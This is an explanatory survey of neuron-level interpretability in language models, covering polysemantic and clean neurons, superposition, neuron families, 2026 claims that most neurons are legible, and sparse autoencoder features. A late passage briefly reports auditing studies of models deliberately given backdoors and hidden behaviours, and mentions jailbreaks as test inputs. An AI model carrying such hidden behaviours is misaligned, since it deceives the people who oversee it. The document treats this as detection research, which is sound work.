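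In their other test, which was causal, Huang and colleagues ran the model on one prompt, recorded some activations, and pasted them into a run on a different prompt. If a neuron carries the year in "The year after 2023 is", then pasting in its activation from the same sentence about the year 2000 should make the model answer 2001. They did this for tasks such as converting units, changing the tense of a verb and naming capitals, and replaced between 1 and 100 percent of the neurons under study. On most tasks, neurons chosen for their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though neurons described as responding to numbers did somewhat better. Replacing a single neuron did not change the model's behaviour in any task.

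Neurons did no better when a person rated them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, then trained a sparse autoencoder on the neurons' activations to obtain 4,096 learned features. One of the authors rated a sample of 162 neurons and features without knowing which were which. The rubric had a maximum of 14 points. It rewarded a confident and specific hypothesis about the unit, strong activations that fitted the hypothesis, and a fitting set of promoted tokens. The median neuron scored 0, which means that the rater could not come up with any hypothesis at all. The median for features was 12. (The rater scored several ranges of activation for each unit, and the 12 is a median over those ranges.)

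A test using Anthropic's model Claude gave the same ranking. Given a description of a unit, Claude predicted whether the unit promoted a particular token. It was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Why the strongest activations mislead

Researchers had found many neurons that seemed clean partly because they usually looked at the text that activates a neuron most strongly. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues did this for BERT, an earlier language model, using four collections of sentences. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they were about people taking things like documents and business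 cards out of pockets and bags. Two annotators looked at the top ten sentences for 25 units, and both saw a pattern in 80 percent of cases, but each unit had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

Random directions showed a pattern just as often, in 82 percent of cases, compared with 14 percent for sentences drawn at random. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours that share a topic, even if the direction itself has no meaning. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the topic changes with the collection.

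This experiment is weaker evidence against neurons than its frequent citation suggests. The units are the 768 coordinates of BERT's final output for a sentence, which have no nonlinearity of their own, so there was little reason to expect them to line up with concepts. Some of them had a stable meaning anyway. For about 2 percent of pairings of a coordinate with a common word, the word became steadily more frequent or steadily rarer as the coordinate's value rose in all four collections, far more than chance would give. The experiment does establish that a common theme in a unit's top ten examples is very weak evidence that the unit has a single function.

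MLP neurons can mislead people in much the same way. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes for over 100 properties of text on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse probe is a linear classifier that predicts a property from at most $k$ neurons, so setting $k=1$ finds the single most informative neuron. For compound words such as "prime factors", they found many neurons that fired on the compound but not when either word appeared in another pair. On a wider range of text, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One fired on "prime factors", but 16 of its 20 largest activations over 10 billion tokens were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

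### Shared neurons and dedicated neurons

The case for superposition requires that a model can still extract a clear signal from neurons like these. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues found an example with the phrase "social security". Three neurons in one layer respond to it, but each also responds to many other phrases, some more strongly. Adding the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else in the sample.

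This works because the other phrases differ from neuron to neuron. If each neuron activates at 1 on every phrase it responds to, and "social security" is the only phrase all three share, their activations sum to 3 for that phrase and at most 2 for any other. It also helps that only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so the neurons never have to represent two at once.

Bricken and colleagues looked for a function that no single neuron performs. One of their learned features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13 percent of the training text but 81 percent of the tokens on which the feature is active, and removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic. The feature's direction draws on at least 27 neurons. The neuron that tracks it most closely responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Arabic appears only once across the top 20 examples for all 512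 neurons, so anyone studying the model neuron by neuron would have missed the feature.

They also argue that neurons would be shared even without superposition. Take a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations A, B, C and D, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only in situation A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is

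$$\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3\approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2\approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues found this in practice too. They trained models whose neurons typically fired one at a time, which removed the superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. So the sceptic's conclusion doesn't depend entirely on superposition being the right explanation.

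The probes also found neurons, mostly in the middle layers, that seem to respond to only one kind of text, such as French, code in the programming language Go, or US patents. When Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues set such a neuron to zero, the model got worse at that kind of text and hardly changed elsewhere. In the smallest model, zeroing one neuron raised the loss on French by 8 percent on average. In the largest, which has about 40 times as many neurons, it raised the loss by 0.2 percent. The researchers suggest that a feature like French gets a dedicated neuron because it is important and hard to store in superposition. The model has to gather evidence for it from many small clues, so there is no sharp boundary between French and slight interference from other features.

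On this evidence, the case against neurons is strongest in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues report in the same probing study that the first quarter of the MLP layers appear to use much more superposition than the rest. They infer this from large input weights combined with large negative biases, which their idealised model of superposition predicts. But universal neurons in GPT-2 have the same combination, and in that later study Gurnee and colleagues expected those neurons to be cleaner than average, so the weights alone can't show which neurons are shared between features.

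### Recurring is different from being clean

The figure of 1 to 5 percent, also from the later GPT-2 study, is the share of neurons that are universal, though it is easily misread as the share that are clean. Gurnee and colleagues hoped that counting universal neurons would roughly indicate how many neurons are independently meaningful, but they sorted only the universal ones into families. Finding that most of these have clear functions doesn't indicate how many of the other 97,000 neurons in GPT-2 medium do.

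A clean neuron can fail the test for universality, because the test depends on finding a single matching neuron in each of the other models. Suppose one model has a neuron that fires on all words in capital letters. Another has three neurons, one each for abbreviations, constants in code and emphasis in online posts. If the three cases are equally common and capitals are rare overall, the first neuron's correlation with each of the three is about $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58. Subtracting a typical control value of, say, 0.2 leaves 0.38, well below the cutoff of 0.5. All four neurons have an obvious function, but none counts as universal. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues expect larger models to divide up the work this way, and used capital letters as their example.

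Comparing how well neurons and learned features recur across training runs has a similar problem. Bricken and colleagues trained their one-layer model twice and found that the median correlation between a feature and its best match in the other run was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. But each feature had 4,096 candidate matches, while each neuron had only 512. A larger pool would produce better matches even if features were no more reproducible, so pool size may explain some of the gap.

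The bell curves are also weaker evidence than they look. A neuron whose pre-activations follow a bell curve could still have a coherent set of inputs in its upper tail, where it has most of its effect. The pre-activations of a neuron that tracks a quantity, such as how formal a text is, might well follow a bell curve too. The shape does make it unlikely that the neuron is a simple on-off detector.

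### How much the low scores prove

A low score can mean that the neuron has no clear function or that the describer was not good enough to find it. Direct evidence supports the second possibility. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than humans did, that better describing models got higher scores, and that GPT-4 could not explain many interesting neurons. Prompting it to generate counterexamples and revise its descriptions also helped.

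Bills and colleagues also restricted the format to one short description per neuron, based only on the text that activates it. A neuron that fires on full stops might serve to capitalize the next word, and a description of its inputs would leave that out. This format is probably least suited to prediction and suppression neurons, because they are grouped by their effect on the output. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead divides the text that activates a neuron into several groups and describes each separately. A neuron with three describable jobs is still polysemantic, so this doesn't support the idea of one neuron per concept, but such a neuron can still be understood.

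Huang and colleagues' causal test hints that the descriptions were at fault. When they chose neurons more simply, by how well their activations tracked the relevant words, those neurons had much larger effects than the ones picked out by GPT-4's descriptions. In the first layer, the best 20 percent of neurons by this measure accounted for 80 percent of the whole layer's effect. That is still hundreds of neurons, so the result gives little support to the idea that a single neuron represents a concept. But the test is hard for a single neuron to pass, because a neuron that supplies a hundredth of the evidence for an answer could have a clear function and still never change the answer by itself.

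Huang and colleagues count a neuron as firing whenever its activation is above zero, so 0.01 counts as much as 5. Bricken and colleagues divided the range from zero to a unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. They had good reason to do this, because many neurons look clean only at the top of the range. *Beyond Top Activations*, a more recent paper on human ratings of descriptions, also attributes unreliable results to looking only at the strongest activations. But a neuron's direct effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so a neuron that has a clear role only when strongly active could still have most of its effect in that range. A fair rating would weight each activation by its effect, and neither study did this.

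The median of 0 is also limited evidence because it comes from one rater and one model, which had to fit all of its MLP computation into a single layer of 512 neurons. The rubric credits a unit for the tokens it promotes but not for those it suppresses, so a clean suppression neuron would lose points. That can't explain a median of 0, but it does mean the rubric would score one of the main families too low.

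It's less clear that the size of the models biased the results against neurons. Larger models do seem to have dedicated neurons for some properties, such as facts about people. But OpenAI found that its method worked worse on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to describe.

### Selecting the neurons that look clean

Defenders of neurons can point to the French neuron, the entropy neurons and many others. Sceptics reply that searching hundreds of thousands of neurons for ones that look clean, then sorting those into families, is guaranteed to produce clean families. For example, a sparse probe with $k=1$ returns the best neuron in a layer for a given property, and the GPT-2 families come from neurons that had already passed a cutoff. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) is unusually open about this selection. It defends its results against the illusion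 described by Bolukbasi and colleagues partly by saying that it studies neurons that predict a particular next token, which are more likely to behave consistently than neurons in general. It also leaves activations outside the neurons' highest range for future work.

I think the objection is right about how common clean neurons are and wrong about whether they exist.

 

A probe picks a neuron because its activations track French, which doesn't guarantee that setting the neuron to zero will make the model worse at French and nothing else. If it does, that is separate evidence that the neuron is specific to French, but other functions are still difficult to rule out. In the probing study, one neuron identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly on the test set, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations in ordinary text. The rest were section headings, which the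 test set had barely included. Even a random sample of text would miss a second function that was rare enough.

The evidence against neurons also comes from selected examples. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the Arabic feature and the others they examined closely because these were easy to analyse. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for superposition in compound words because such words are especially well suited to it. These examples don't show how much of a large model works the same way.

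To estimate how common clean neurons are, researchers have to examine every neuron or a random sample. Bills and colleagues examined every neuron, but their describer performed worse than people. Estimates from 2026 use much stronger describers and are far more favourable to neurons. Cammarata, who had the idea of using GPT-4 to describe neurons, is now one of those arguing that neurons were legible all along.

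## The case that families reflect real computation and that most neurons are legible

Defenders of neurons make two claims. The weaker claim is that the known families are real parts of the model, even if most neurons belong to none of them. The stronger claim is that most neurons, whether or not they belong to a family, have a function that someone could describe in a sentence or two. The weaker claim has older and better evidence. Much of the case for the stronger one appeared in October and November 2026 and came from a single company, Goodfire.

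### Why the known families are hard to explain away

If the families existed only because people see patterns everywhere, random directions should produce them as readily as neurons do. Gurnee and colleagues' random mixtures already suggested otherwise for activations, and a short calculation shows what to expect for outputs. A neuron that raises the scores of 2 tokens in a vocabulary of 100 has a kurtosis of about 48, which is 45 above the value for a bell curve. Now mix $n$ such neurons in equal parts. If their effects on the vocabulary are independent, the kurtosis of the mixture is

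$$K_n = 3+\frac{45}{n}$$

With 100 neurons, the mixture's kurtosis is 3.45. With 4,096, the number in one layer of GPT-2 medium, nobody could tell the mixture from a bell curve. So a random direction would look like noise even in a layer made entirely of clean prediction neurons. Gerstner and Schütze found more than 1,700 neurons in OLMo-7B with a kurtosis above 231, which is hard to explain unless training lined something up with the neuron axes.

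This calculation uses only the model's weights, so a misleading choice of text can't have produced the result. Finding neurons that respond to context usually requires some text, but a small amount can be enough. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) examines attention heads in GPT-2 small whose attention is spread broadly and depends little on content. It uses a single calibration text to approximate the combined influence of several of these heads on later neurons. This approximation revealed first-layer neurons with interpretable roles, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English.

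The case is most complete for entropy neurons, because their weights and their effects both indicate the same function. In GPT-2 small, these neurons write nearly all of their output into the effective null space, which has about a dozen dimensions. A random direction would have on average only 12/768, or 1.6 percent, of its squared length there. The ablations that traced the neurons' effect to LayerNorm confirmed the function their weights suggest. Neurons can also work together in traceable ways. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used neurons to build circuits that causally affect the model's output.

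None of this requires most neurons to be clean. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that the neuron axes were privileged, as measured by kurtosis, but that only 4 percent of the learned features corresponded well to a single neuron. Another 4 percent drew on two to ten neurons, and the remaining 92 percent were spread over many. Someone who doubts that neurons are the right unit can therefore fully accept the modest claim.

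### The image-model evidence, reread

The belief that models pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons comes largely from two examples in InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. One was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The other was a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Chris Olah found the circuit in 2019 and thought the network was storing the car feature in a combination of unrelated neurons so that later layers could recover it. Cammarata now considers both examples errors.

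He now reads the first neuron as a detector of V shapes. According to the Chinese technology site 雷峰网's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, foxes' pointed faces, flames and the jets of a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round things lower its activation. Researchers had relied on synthetic images, which an algorithm adjusts until a neuron responds as strongly as possible. The training photos contained so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in those images, which made the neuron look like an animal detector.

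By the same account, the supposed dog neurons respond to objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, as many cars and dogs do. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network uses the combination that was supposed to encode the car. This is more damaging, because storing a feature in superposition is useful only if a later part of the network can recover it. He says he never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no published examples.

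"V shape" could describe a real shared feature or just be an excuse for grouping unrelated objects. A broad enough description can fit almost any two objects, so this one has to predict new cases, and the foxes and flames are some evidence that it does.

According to 雷峰网, Cammarata also tried to force superposition by cutting one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, but they covered more. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten separate curve detectors. If networks always packed unrelated features together when they ran out of neurons, those ten should have been hard to interpret, so this is good evidence that a shortage of neurons doesn't always cause superposition. It is weaker evidence about rare features, because curves are common in photographs, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues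 also avoid superposition when features are common.

The last layer of InceptionV1 seemed hopeless to interpret when researchers first studied it. Cammarata reports that with later improvements in architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible. If he is right, the original neurons were hard to interpret because of that model's design and the tools used to study it. The same may not hold for language models, which have to store far more rare facts than image classifiers do.

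### How a neuron might acquire unrelated jobs

Cammarata proposes an alternative to superposition that he calls recursive generalization. In this pattern, a neuron starts with one job and develops related ones, which can lead to others in turn. His example from a language model is a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". The triggers "iy" and "do it yourself" would seem unrelated to someone who saw only the trained model, but someone who had watched the neuron during training would have seen that "diy" connects them.

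Which explanation is right affects how an observer can interpret the model. If features share a neuron only because they rarely occur together, an observer who knows one can infer almost nothing about the others and has to separate them first. If they share a neuron because one grew out of another, knowing any of them helps identify the rest. Cammarata tested the second explanation by retraining InceptionV1 in its original form and tracking the least legible neurons he could find. They expanded to cover related features, as his account predicts.

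But a chain of reasonable steps can connect almost anything. The vision example in 雷峰网's summary links rapeseed flowers to broccoli through yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. A useful control would be to show a judge the triggers of two neurons as if they belonged to one, and count how often the judge still finds a plausible chain. Related triggers also don't rule out superposition, because superposition can group correlated features, as it did in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues.

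*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) reaches a similar position from theory. Linsefors expects a well-trained model near full capacity to compress features in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons. Compressing features everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression freed. The residual stream also needs compression more than the neurons do. In GPT-2 small, for instance, 36,864 neurons share a residual stream of 768 dimensions, or 48 neurons per dimension. Even if Linsefors is right, each neuron may not represent a single feature, because a layer could represent no more features than it has neurons and still spread each feature over several of them.

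### What the 90 percent counts

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He calls the audits behind these figures preliminary and the whole essay a working hypothesis.

The essay contrasts this with the OpenAI project of 2023, which found about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports a matching count of 5,203 GPT-2 neurons for which GPT-4's description captured more than half of the variance. The two percentages measure different things, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 is not necessarily a reversal. The 1.7 percent is the share of neurons whose activations a description could predict to a certain standard, while the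 90 percent rests on a judgement about how many jobs a pole has, in a different and much larger model.

Counting poles rather than neurons also raises the figure. If each pole has a 90 percent chance of having one main job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles each have one main job in only 81 percent of neurons. Even in those neurons, the positive and negative poles may have unrelated jobs.

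How many jobs a neuron seems to have depends heavily on its weak activations, as Cammarata acknowledges. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Suppose it fires on 1,000 tokens, with the strongest 100 in passages about the Titanic, the next 300 about other voyages, and the weakest 600 about steam engines. Someone who reads only the strongest 100 could correctly report one job, while someone who reads all 1,000 could correctly report three, or one if "travel in the age of steam" counts as a single job.

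Tools can also make a neuron look more mixed than it is. Cammarata's software listed unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it looked only at the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" was about to come next. He says most apparently unrelated jobs have a similar explanation when he examines them closely. In small samples judged on strong activations, he reports that about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He doesn't think much depends on the exact number, and included one partly because early readers felt lost without it. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) announced a labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

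### Grouping a neuron's circuits into modes

Tigges and colleagues try to avoid some of these arguments by counting what a neuron does inside the model instead of the topics that activate it. The study supplies more detailed evidence, but it isn't an independent check on Cammarata's essay because he is a coauthor. They study Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons (experts) and leaves the others idle.

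One method traces which earlier neurons drove a given neuron's firing and which later neurons used the result. These neurons and their connections form a subcircuit. The method repeats this over many contexts and clusters the subcircuits, which groups firings with similar causes and consequences. Each cluster is a mode, meaning one computational job. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes.

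*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) cites several earlier studies that split neurons into clusters for strong activations, and describes K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, as a simple way to do it. Using circuits brings the clusters closer to the neuron's causal role. It also lets two texts on unrelated topics share a mode if the model processes them similarly.

Someone still has to decide how similar two subcircuits must be to count as one mode. Take the neuron in Llama that promotes "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel. Suppose its two subcircuits have nothing in common upstream and are identical downstream, and that each half gets equal weight. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no overlap, is then 0.5. A threshold of 0.4 gives one mode and a threshold of 0.6 gives two. What counts as one job is still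 ambiguous, but it now depends on the similarity of two circuits, which researchers can at least measure, rather than on the meaning of a text.

Tigges and colleagues report that most neurons have either a single mode or one mode with far more causal importance than the rest. "Most" is a weaker claim than 90 percent, and they state that some neurons are polysemantic. The finding also concerns strong firings. They justify this focus by reporting that neurons have most of their downstream influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, and that removing the weakest 92 percent of expert activations raises the loss by only 2.9 percent. This addresses the problem of misleading top examples better than earlier studies did, because it gives a causal reason to focus on the strongest activations. Shone and Dunlap, who worked at Anthropic, found a compatible result in another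 model, where a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at the same moment in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Any clustering method will return clusters, and a language model asked to name them will usually produce names, so the study includes random-direction baselines. A random direction through a layer also has strong activations, with upstream causes and downstream effects. If those activations sorted into equally few and equally clear modes, the neatness would come from the text or the method rather than the neuron axes. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions in BERT looked as meaningful as individual neurons. The headline results on descriptions cover only neurons, so they can show that neurons are describable, but not that they are easier to describe than other directions.

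The choice of model may also make neurons look cleaner. inneratom-ai found that neurons inside experts look unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent cleanness seemed to come from this routing. inneratom-ai hasn't tested this on the model from the Goodfire study, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is. Cammarata says that dense models, which have no router, look about as clean.

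### What the tests of descriptions establish

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. They then tested how well a second language model, acting as a judge, could use each description.

The judge could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This rules out useless descriptions, but random text is an easy contrast. For example, a neuron that fires only on Colorado might be described as "US states". If one random passage in twenty mentions a state, the judge gets every Colorado passage right and wrongly accepts 5 percent of the others. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 97.5 percent, although the description is wrong about 49 of the 50 states. If the random passages were replaced with ones about Utah and Nevada, the same judge would score 50 percent. Huang and colleagues found errors of this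 kind in the descriptions from 2023, so it makes sense to test new ones on closely related passages.

Simulation is a more demanding test. The judge uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token, and these predictions replace the real activations while the model runs. If the description is good, this should repair much of the damage from ablating the neuron. In the range of strong activations, simulation repaired 73 percent of the repairable damage. If ablation does 100 units of damage and at most 80 can be repaired, that is about 58 units.

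The simulation test gives more weight to mistakes that affect the model, so a description that confuses Colorado with Utah loses credit wherever the difference matters to the output. But a good score for one neuron doesn't show that many simulated neurons would work together. Each introduces some error, and in a model with many layers these errors could add up or partly cancel.

The third result is that the descriptions made it possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Memorising the examples behind a description couldn't produce this result, which shows that the description identifies something that drives the neuron. The description may still be incomplete, because text matching only one of the things a neuron responds to can be enough to exceed the corpus maximum. For example, a description of the Colorado neuron that left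 out tornadoes could still pass this test.

### Unusual inputs and complex behaviour

A description that works on ordinary text may fail in the situations people most want to understand. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability should help anticipate problems nobody has seen yet, so the choice of prompts is crucial. The post proposes testing the neuron results on patterns a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on "glitch" tokens that trigger strange behaviour, on system prompts and on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards. It also suggests that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

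If a behaviour occurs in one passage per million, a random sample of 100,000 passages has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Even a large change in loss on that one passage would barely move the average. Searching a 10-billion-token corpus helps with rare topics, but a corpus of ordinary text may contain few or no successful jailbreaks. A neuron with one function in that corpus could therefore have another that only appears when someone attacks the model.

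Writing new text to activate a neuron partly tests whether its description holds outside the corpus, because the text doesn't have to resemble the corpus. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied fine-tuned models that researchers had deliberately given backdoors and other problems. They compared the neurons of these models with those of the original versions, and found that neurons helped an auditor uncover the hidden behaviours. As detectors of harmful text, neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These results show that neurons can be useful outside ordinary text, but they don't test whether a description written from ordinary text still holds there.

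Other critics accept that neurons may be readable but doubt how much follows from that. Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda thinks Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026). *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, includes two more critics. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings.

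Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right, because describing one part is much easier than explaining what many parts do together. If a prediction depends on 1,000 active neurons, 499,500 pairs of them might interact, and so might larger groups. Knowing that one neuron promotes "John" doesn't explain why the model answers "John" to one question about the Gospels and "Luke" to another. Explaining that requires tracing the evidence for each name through the network. Cammarata concedes, in the same digest, that some readers have taken his claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question.

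Still, legible neurons would make that work easier. A researcher who traces a circuit through units with good descriptions can guess what each step does and test the guess, instead of having only a list of numbers to work from.

### Whether one job makes a family

Even if Cammarata is right that nearly every pole has one job, it doesn't follow that nearly every pole belongs to a family. A family needs several members that share a function, and it is useful when membership predicts something else about them. A suppression neuron, for instance, probably sits near the end of the network and is most active just before the tokens it suppresses.

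The Titanic neuron has a good description, but it isn't obvious which family it belongs to. It would fit in "ships", "historical events" or "named things", and each of these families includes more neurons than the last but predicts less about them. At the extreme, a class like Gerstner and Schütze's conditional enrichment neurons includes about a third of the neurons in OLMo-7B but doesn't specify what any of them is about. If most neurons do one-of-a-kind jobs, this work would naturally produce a dictionary with hundreds of thousands of entries, which could be very useful but wouldn't be a classification.

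A neuron can also belong to a family without having a single function. The "John" neuron has two groups of triggers but promotes the same name for both, so its output could place it among prediction neurons. Other neurons may need a separate label for each pole or mode. And if neurons grow in the way Cammarata describes, a neuron's family can change during training. The "iy" neuron began as a detector of a few letters and would have counted as a token-level neuron then, but that label no longer fitted by the time the neuron responded to "do it yourself".

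Cammarata prefers to treat neurons and circuits differently according to their depth, their role and the patterns they follow, rather than reduce them to a single cleanliness score. Families are compatible with this approach, but new ones would have to do more than group neurons that have good descriptions. In principle, 90 percent of a model's poles could have a clear job even if the families from GPT-2 included fewer than 1 percent of its neurons.

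## Classifications built on learned features

Neurons come with the model, so a researcher who classifies them can't choose where one unit ends and the next begins. Many researchers prefer to train a dictionary on the model's activations and classify the features it learns. If superposition is common, this helps because a function spread over many neurons, such as the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found, becomes a single entry in the dictionary.

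The drawback of learning a dictionary of features is that it adds a step between the model and the classification. The dictionary's size, training objective and random starting point all affect which features it contains.

### How researchers train a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works on an activation vector $x$ from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write its feature activations $f(x)$ and its reconstruction $\hat{x}$ as

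$$f(x)=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each entry of $f(x)$ is the activation of one learned feature, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that feature's direction. There are usually far more features than dimensions. For the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream, Leask and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 98,304 features. Training minimises

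$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\,S(f(x))$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises using many features at once. Some versions add a term that revives features that have stopped firing. In the original design, $S$ is the sum of the activations, known as the L1 penalty. Halving every activation and doubling every column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ would lower this penalty but leave the reconstruction unchanged, so researchers fix the length of the columns at 1. The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be fully active. TopK SAEs avoid this by keeping the $k$ largest activations and setting the rest to zero, and JumpReLU SAEs avoid it by learning a separate threshold for each feature.

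A transcoder uses the same two equations, but $x$ is the input to an MLP layer and the target is the layer's output, so the first term of the loss becomes $\lVert \mathrm{MLP}(x)-\hat{x}\rVert^2$. Each feature's encoder row shows which inputs activate it, and its decoder column shows what it adds to the predicted output. An SAE trained on the layer's output would describe that output without showing how the layer produced it.

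A transcoder has the same form as GPT-2's MLP layer, but it is wider and keeps most of its neurons off. Its features are therefore direct alternatives to the original neurons as units to classify, and some closely match a single original neuron. But two networks can produce similar outputs by different steps, so a transcoder that closely reproduces the layer's outputs may still misdescribe how the layer computes them.

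### Classes of learned features

One classification sorts features by their role in an attribution graph, a diagram that shows which features were active on a single prompt and how much each contributed to later features and to the prediction. Some features sit close to the input and respond to particular tokens. Others respond to something more abstract, such as a topic, and still others promote particular next tokens.

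*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) calls a feature an output feature if it causes a change in the model's output that is easy to describe. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. The paper describes such features by increasing their activation and having a second model summarise which next tokens become more likely. On average, features whose inputs were hard to describe had effects that were slightly easier to describe. A classification based only on activating text would therefore miss some output features, just as it would miss some prediction neurons.

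Researchers also separate features by how often they fire. Most fire rarely, but SAEs usually contain some dense features, which fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* provides evidence against the common suspicion that these are a by-product of training. The researchers removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense features. Removing the directions of the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect.

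They sorted the dense features into six classes:

- Position features track the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence.
- Meaningful-word features distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words like "the".
- Alphabet features raise or lower the scores of next tokens that begin with a certain letter.
- Nullspace features lie partly in the effective null space, and some of them act like entropy neurons.
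- PCA features reconstruct the direction along which activations vary most.
- Context-binding features fire on long stretches of text about one subject, but the subject changes from text to text.

Features in the last class, called context-binding features, mark different subjects in different texts. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Strengthening one of these features pushed the model's continuation towards the subject that the feature had marked in that text. A judge found 2 to 5 percent of the continuations unclear when comparing them with examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 percent unclear when comparing them with examples from other texts. These features may work as placeholders for the current subject, although they could also represent a general property that nobody has recognised.

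Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so representing both directions along a line takes two features, which are like the two poles of a gated neuron. The six classes account for less than half of the dense features, which are a small part of the dictionary.

A third kind of classification is hierarchical. When researchers train a larger dictionary, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text. They also broke features down by training a small SAE on the decoder directions of a larger one. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, German things, astronomy, electricity and words that begin with E. Given descriptions of a feature's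 parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73 percent of the time. The parts explained only 55 percent of the variance in the feature directions, so the breakdown is far from complete. Still, it groups "Einstein" with other science features by their directions rather than by a person's judgment.

Several of these classes correspond to neuron families:

| Function | Neuron family | Learned features |
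|---|---|---|
| Detect a token | Unigram neurons, token detectors | Single-token features |
| Track position | Position neurons | Position features |
| Promote a set of next tokens | Prediction neurons | Output features, some alphabet features |
| Suppress a set of next tokens | Suppression neurons | Some alphabet features |
| Regulate confidence | Entropy neurons | Some nullspace features |
| Switch off an attention head | Attention-deactivation neurons | No named class |
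| Mark the current subject, whatever it is | No named family | Context-binding features |
| Cover a narrower case of a broader unit | No named family | Split features |

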